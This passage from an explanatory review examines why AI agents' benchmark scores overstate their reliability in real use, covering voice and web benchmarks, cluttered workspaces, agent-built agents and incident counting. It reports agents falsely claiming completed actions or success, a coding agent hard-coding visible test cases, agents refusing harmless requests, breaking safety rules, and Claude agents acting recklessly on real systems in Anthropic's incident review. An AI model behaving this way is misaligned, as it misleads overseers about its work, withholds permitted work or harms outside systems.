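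An earlier study, *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), also found that impatience did relatively little harm. However, its largest loss, an average of 29.1%, came when customers drifted to unrelated topics, while switching goals was the mildest problem for Yang and colleagues' leading models. The studies' designs may explain the conflict. The earlier study's simulated customer responded to the agent, so a digression could take the conversation off topic, whereas Yang and colleagues' prewritten customer returned to the task on schedule.

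The simulated customers in *τ-Emotion-Bench* can end a conversation when they become dissatisfied, which counts as a failure if the task is incomplete. The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains. With Qwen simulating the customers, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 55.9% success but completed only 32.2% of tasks on all three tries. The main results include no calm customers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this inconsistency was due to the customers' emotions.

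### Speech in place of text

Phone calls add problems that typed messages don't have, such as misheard names and interruptions. For *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) converted 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench into simulated calls. GPT-4.1 wrote the caller's words and another model spoke them. The researchers tested voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which process speech directly and can listen while they talk.

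In the clean condition, callers had American accents, didn't interrupt and spoke over a quiet telephone line. The realistic condition added varied accents, background noise, dropped audio and interruptions. Success across all three domains fell from 31% to 26% for Google's model (83% of its clean-condition success), from 49% to 35% for OpenAI's (72%) and from 51% to 38% for xAI's (76%).

The researchers also added each difficulty separately in the retail tasks.

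| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All added | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered success most on average, but nearly all of the drop came from two of the three models. The exact figures are uncertain because a single run of the 114 retail tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. xAI's model did worse with accents alone than with all the difficulties combined, which is hard to explain except by chance or some unusual interaction.

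The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. Some failures didn't involve mishearing. In one call, the agent said it had updated the customer's address although it hadn't called any tool. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that were easier in text or in clean audio. They attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller.

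GPT-5 solved 85% of the same tasks in text, but comparing this with the voice results overstates the effect of speech, because the voice models were also weaker at reasoning. GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, scored 54% in text, close to the best clean voice result. The best voice score rose sharply when xAI released a voice model that reasons. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* page reports 67% for this model in April 2026, or about 79% of the leading text score. Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for the same model, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, so the size of the remaining gap between voice and text is uncertain.

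No people took part in these calls, and the accents came from synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller has a perfect memory and more patience than real callers. A real customer may hang up if the agent keeps getting her email address wrong.

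## Live websites, real work and incident reports

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled the conditions, so they had to decide which changes to make. They give up some of that control when they test agents on live websites and in cluttered workspaces to get closer to ordinary use. Incident reports come from settings where researchers controlled almost nothing.

### A fall from 90% on live websites

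In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while the other four scored between 28% and 31%. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% for both Operator and Browser Use on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, but Browser Use scored 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web.

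WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both run on live websites, so a move from a tidy test to the real web doesn't explain this fall in scores. The two benchmarks differ mainly in their tasks and scoring. WebVoyager covers 15 websites, and many of its tasks are easy. A simple program that typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model, also accepted many false reports of success and agreed with people on only 74% to 79% of runs. The fall therefore shows mainly that the earlier scores were too high, and it is weak evidence about how agents cope when a website changes.

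Operator's mistakes support this reading. In nearly 58% of its failures, it set a filter or sorting option wrongly or left one out, errors it could have made just as easily on a site that never changed.

The study does contain good evidence of how fast websites change. It checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded web pages, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. An agent can still complete some of these tasks, but only by reading the current page rather than repeating clicks memorised from the recordings.

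### Scores since 2025

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports independent runs of Online-Mind2Web with two scaffolds and twelve models. The best combination, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, scored 42.3%. By July 2026, Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, a page of results judged mainly by people, listed Hark's Handoff at 97.67% (293 of 300 tasks) and Yutori's Navigator at 97.3%. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% for Browser Use, the company he runs. Steel.dev warns that human judges, the benchmark's own automatic judge and companies' custom judges can give the same agent different scores.

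The best agents have therefore closed nearly all of the gap on this benchmark. Its tasks are easier than those on the open web in one respect, because Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection and promised to replace any task that became impossible. The tasks are also public, and the OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, asks developers not to train on them. Not all recent systems score this high. ACT-2, an agent that uses GPT-5.4, scored 57.3% on the Careerflow list, including 81.9% on easy tasks and 35.1% on hard ones.

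Agents did much worse on tasks that end in a change, such as a purchase, a booking or a job application. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 such tasks on 144 live websites. Its software blocks the final request before it reaches the site, so an agent can go through a whole purchase without placing an order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model, although a person had completed every one in the same recording setup.

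Some sites blocked the agents as bots. Some agents refused harmless requests, and many reached the last confirmation page but did not press the button. Stopping there can be sensible, since a customer may want to check an order before paying, but it counts as a failure because the agent was asked to finish. GPT-5.4 quit 85 of its 153 runs and averaged only 13 tool calls per task. Its 6.5% score probably reflects how readily it stops in this scaffold more than how well it can use a website.

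Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong results on older web benchmarks do not transfer to live sites. But nobody ran their 153 tasks on controlled copies of the sites, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the live sites and how much from harder tasks.

### Separating the agent's limits from the website's

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites mix the agent's limitations with actions the site did not allow or information it did not provide. The paper therefore keeps the task the same and varies the merchant. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that a website may take years to change significantly, and that the correct answer to a task may change in the meantime. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), it is also unclear whether published WebVoyager scores would be stable across runs.

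*WebPageBench* (2026) avoids these problems by using mock websites. It can set the same task, with the same condition for success, once with a pop-up calendar and once with a plain date field, so that only the interface differs. The sites record every action, and a program uses this record to decide whether the agent succeeded. Agents reported success far more often than they succeeded by this measure, and the size of the gap depended on the scaffold. A company that relies on its agent's own reports of success would therefore overestimate how reliable the agent is.

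### Everyday requests in a cluttered workspace

An agent working with a person's own files may find that they are outdated or contradict each other, though it faces no bot checks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with a workspace of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, spreadsheets and saved web pages. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

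Between November 7 and December 2, 2026, the researchers ran 19 models for a total of 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra led with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. These scores measure how well agents do in a cluttered workspace, but not how much the clutter lowers success, because the tasks have no tidy version for comparison. Reviewers also considered difficulty when accepting tasks, guided by sample runs from two of the tested models.

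Many failures were also less serious than a pass rate near 60% suggests. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for a group. An old listing shows one place as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times. In 518 attempts, the only fault was that the recommendation did not name its supporting files, which the request had asked for. Someone planning a dinner would probably accept most of these answers, though an accountant might not accept a payment that lacked its source.

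Some agents completed their tasks but broke safety rules, which is a worse failure than a missing source. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that, in the November results for twelve models, 2,589 of 26,151 otherwise correct runs (about one in ten) broke a safety rule. A test that checked only correctness would have passed them all.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries and 48.8% on all three. If its chance of passing had been 62.5% on every task, these figures would have been about 95% and 24%, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others nearly every time. It passed some tries and failed others on about 26% of tasks, though the automatic judge may have caused some of this variation.

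ShellBench directly measures one kind of environment change by running the same tasks in five scaffolds. The table gives each model's best and worst result.

| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% (Pi) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.3% (Hermes) | 60.0% (OpenClaw, Codex) | 0.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7% (Hermes) | 53.2% (Claude Code) | 0.82 |
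| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 35.4% (Claude Code) | 19.6% (Codex) | 0.55 |

Comparing the best and worst of five results slightly exaggerates the differences. But each result comes from 900 attempts, and the mixed outcomes for GPT-6 Astra imply a standard error of about 1 point on these tasks, so its 10-point loss is real. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical spread between scaffolds (9.6 points) was larger than the spread between models (7.9 points). A company that moves a leading model to a different scaffold may therefore lose more than by switching to another leading model. The study did not fully standardise the services that relayed requests to the models, so they may account for some of the difference.

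### An agent built from two examples

Companies also use coding agents to build other agents. Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to build a returns agent from a written description of the returns process and two sample conversations. The new agent handles both samples perfectly. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how well such an agent would handle the next six customers.

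In the ten tasks that start from scratch, a coding agent must build another agent from a written requirement and two visible cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and see its score on those two cases. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100 against a list derived from the requirement. An agent that crashes, runs out of time or produces nothing readable gets zero. The score therefore measures how the finished agent behaves, not the quality of its code or how well the coding agent used its own tools.

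Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with at least 90 points on the visible cases, but the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The average across all 50 runs was 11.2, so a high visible score did not predict an above-average hidden score. In one of the eleven runs, the coding agent had written the two visible cases into the program.

The fall from above 90 to 9.9 measures more than lost robustness. The researchers designed the hidden cases to test parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so an agent could fail because its builder had never implemented those parts. Many agents also did not work at all. Of 270 hidden-case runs that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ten tasks with two and a half times as long per case and one additional requirement,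 the gap was much smaller but still large, with averages of 70.3 on visible cases and 31.5 on hidden ones.

Another part of the study gives a cleaner comparison, because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. In its five tasks, the coding agent has to improve an existing agent. On average, its changes raised scores by 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions that recognised the visible kinds of request by keyword, which raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the hidden score by 15.1. The kind of case did not change, so most of the apparent improvement came from fitting the agent to particular examples.

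More visible examples did not reliably help. In two tasks, going from none to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points, but going from two to four left one score unchanged and halved the other. Results also varied greatly between builds, with three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same task producing agents that scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The shop would learn more from testing on conversations the builder has never seen than from supplying two more examples. If the first agent does badly, a second build might do much better.

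### Code that passes its tests

A fixed test can also overstate success when the work stays the same. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept code that agents had written for the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents. According to a summary on daily.dev, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the original problem.

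Maintainers also disagree with each other and sometimes reject good human work, so METR adjusted for this by having them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The finding covers only agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, well before the strongest current models. These agents also could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

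METR (2025) had already suggested that automatic scoring may overestimate performance in real use, because it misses faults such as bad formatting. In these reviews the agent and its environment stay the same and only the standard of success changes, as when the human customers in the τ-bench study judged an agent differently from the automatic score. A company that compares a test score with its staff's approval rate could mistake this difference for a loss of reliability after deployment.

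### Where companies put their agents

Surveys of agents in use are skewed towards the work that agents do well enough to keep. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 detailed case studies with a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between July and October 2025. Only 86 of the responses, or 28%, described a system in production or in a pilot. Some of these systems had a few dozen users and others more than a million.

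The researchers found respondents through events for agent developers, an online course and professional networks. Teams that had tried an agent and given up had less reason to attend or answer. The 86 systems are therefore good evidence of how successful teams run agents, but not of how often agents fail when companies first try them.

Teams also make an agent look more reliable when they restrict what it does. Pan and colleagues recommend that companies limit early use to tasks where a person confirms the result, such as finding records of similar failures, and block irreversible actions until they have shown that their controls work. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a high success rate in use may reflect the supervisors' work as well as the agent's.

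Suppose that 70% of the shop's requests are simple returns, 20% are exchanges and 10% are disputes, and that its agent completes 95% of the returns, 80% of the exchanges and 40% of the disputes. If it handled every request, it would succeed 86.5% of the time. The manager sends exchanges and disputes to people, so the agent's recorded success rate is 95%. A year later she lets the agent handle exchanges too, and the rate falls to about 92%. It falls because exchanges are harder, though neither the agent nor its environment has become worse. To detect a real decline, she would have to compare the agent's success rate on simple returns in both years.

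### Incidents

Incident reports can reveal failures that no researcher thought to test. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2025, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court. Neither case clearly involved an agent that acts through tools, and neither shows that a change in the environment caused the failure. Both failures came to light because someone had a reason to check and the error was serious enough to pursue.

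*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents from that year in which Claude models were working as agents in its security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and their actions affected real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

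The prompt described one environment but the observations came from another, and the agents gave too much weight to the prompt. In ToolMaze, a true warning in the prompt helped agents distrust faulty tools. Telling an agent about its environment can therefore improve its behaviour, but can do great harm if the information is wrong. These cases show that such a failure can happen, but not how often a model would make the same mistake. They give developers good reason to check a test's connections instead of relying on what they have told the model.

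### The missing denominator

Incident reports usually give the number of failures but not the number of opportunities to fail, and calculating a failure rate requires both. Nobody can calculate the error rate of the airline's chatbot without knowing how many customers asked it about fares. Anthropic's four cases would imply a much higher failure rate if ten test runs had been accidentally connected to the internet than if ten thousand had. A rise in reported incidents may mean that agents have become less reliable, that companies use them more, or that people have started looking for failures.

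Driverless cars show how much the denominator matters. California required companies testing these cars to report their mileage and every time a car left autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. Pan and colleagues analysed the records from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
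| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars had driven about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in fewer than 100,000 miles. These rates are an incomplete measure of reliability, because a mile on an empty road is easier than a mile in a city centre and a disengagement is not the same as a crash.

The monthly records also show whether a system is improving. Pan and colleagues model the expected number of failures in month t as

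expected failures = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β its change per month. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2%, but its disengagements varied about twice as much from month to month as independent events would. After the researchers allowed for that, the trend could easily have been chance. Agents' failures may cluster in the same way, and an analysis that treats them as independent can find trends that don't exist.

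An agent's failure rate can be calculated per task, per hour of work or per tool call, and the choice can change which of two agents looks more reliable. Suppose one agent fails 20 of 1,000 tasks that take five tool calls each, and another fails 30 of 1,000 tasks that take thirty calls each. The first has the lower failure rate per task (2% against 3%) but the higher rate per call (0.4% against 0.1%). A manager who wants to know how many customers will have a problem needs the rate per task.

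### Records that would give a failure rate

Pan and colleagues say a useful log would link each task to the versions of the model, tools and policies in use. It would also record what the agent read and did, when a person stepped in, what changed outside the system, how serious any failure was and how staff repaired it. The log has to include successful tasks, since they make up most of the total needed to calculate a failure rate. Existing registries of agent incidents help engineers find similar cases, but they lack this information about ordinary use.

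Someone also has to find the failures that nobody reported. Suppose the shop's agent handles 50,000 returns and 40 customers (0.08%) complain. Staff then check 500 randomly chosen returns that drew no complaint and find mistakes in 10 of them. That suggests about 1,000 unreported failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 500 to 1,800. Even at the low end of that interval, at least nine in ten failures would have drawn no complaint. Such checks matter most for silent errors, which neither the customer nor the agent may notice.

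A short record without failures is also limited evidence. When an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After the agent handles 300 returns without a failure, the shop can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but it would need about 3,000 such returns to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

The shop could not tell from good records alone whether a particular change caused a fall in reliability. If it replaced its order lookup tool on the first day of the holiday season and failures rose, either the new tool or the holiday customers could be responsible. To separate the two, it could send a randomly chosen tenth of requests to the new tool for a week and the rest to the old one. Both groups would have a similar mix of customers and use the same model, so a difference in failure rates too large to be explained by chance would be due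 to the tool. This would be a controlled comparison like those in the earlier experiments, but with real customers and naturally occurring faults.
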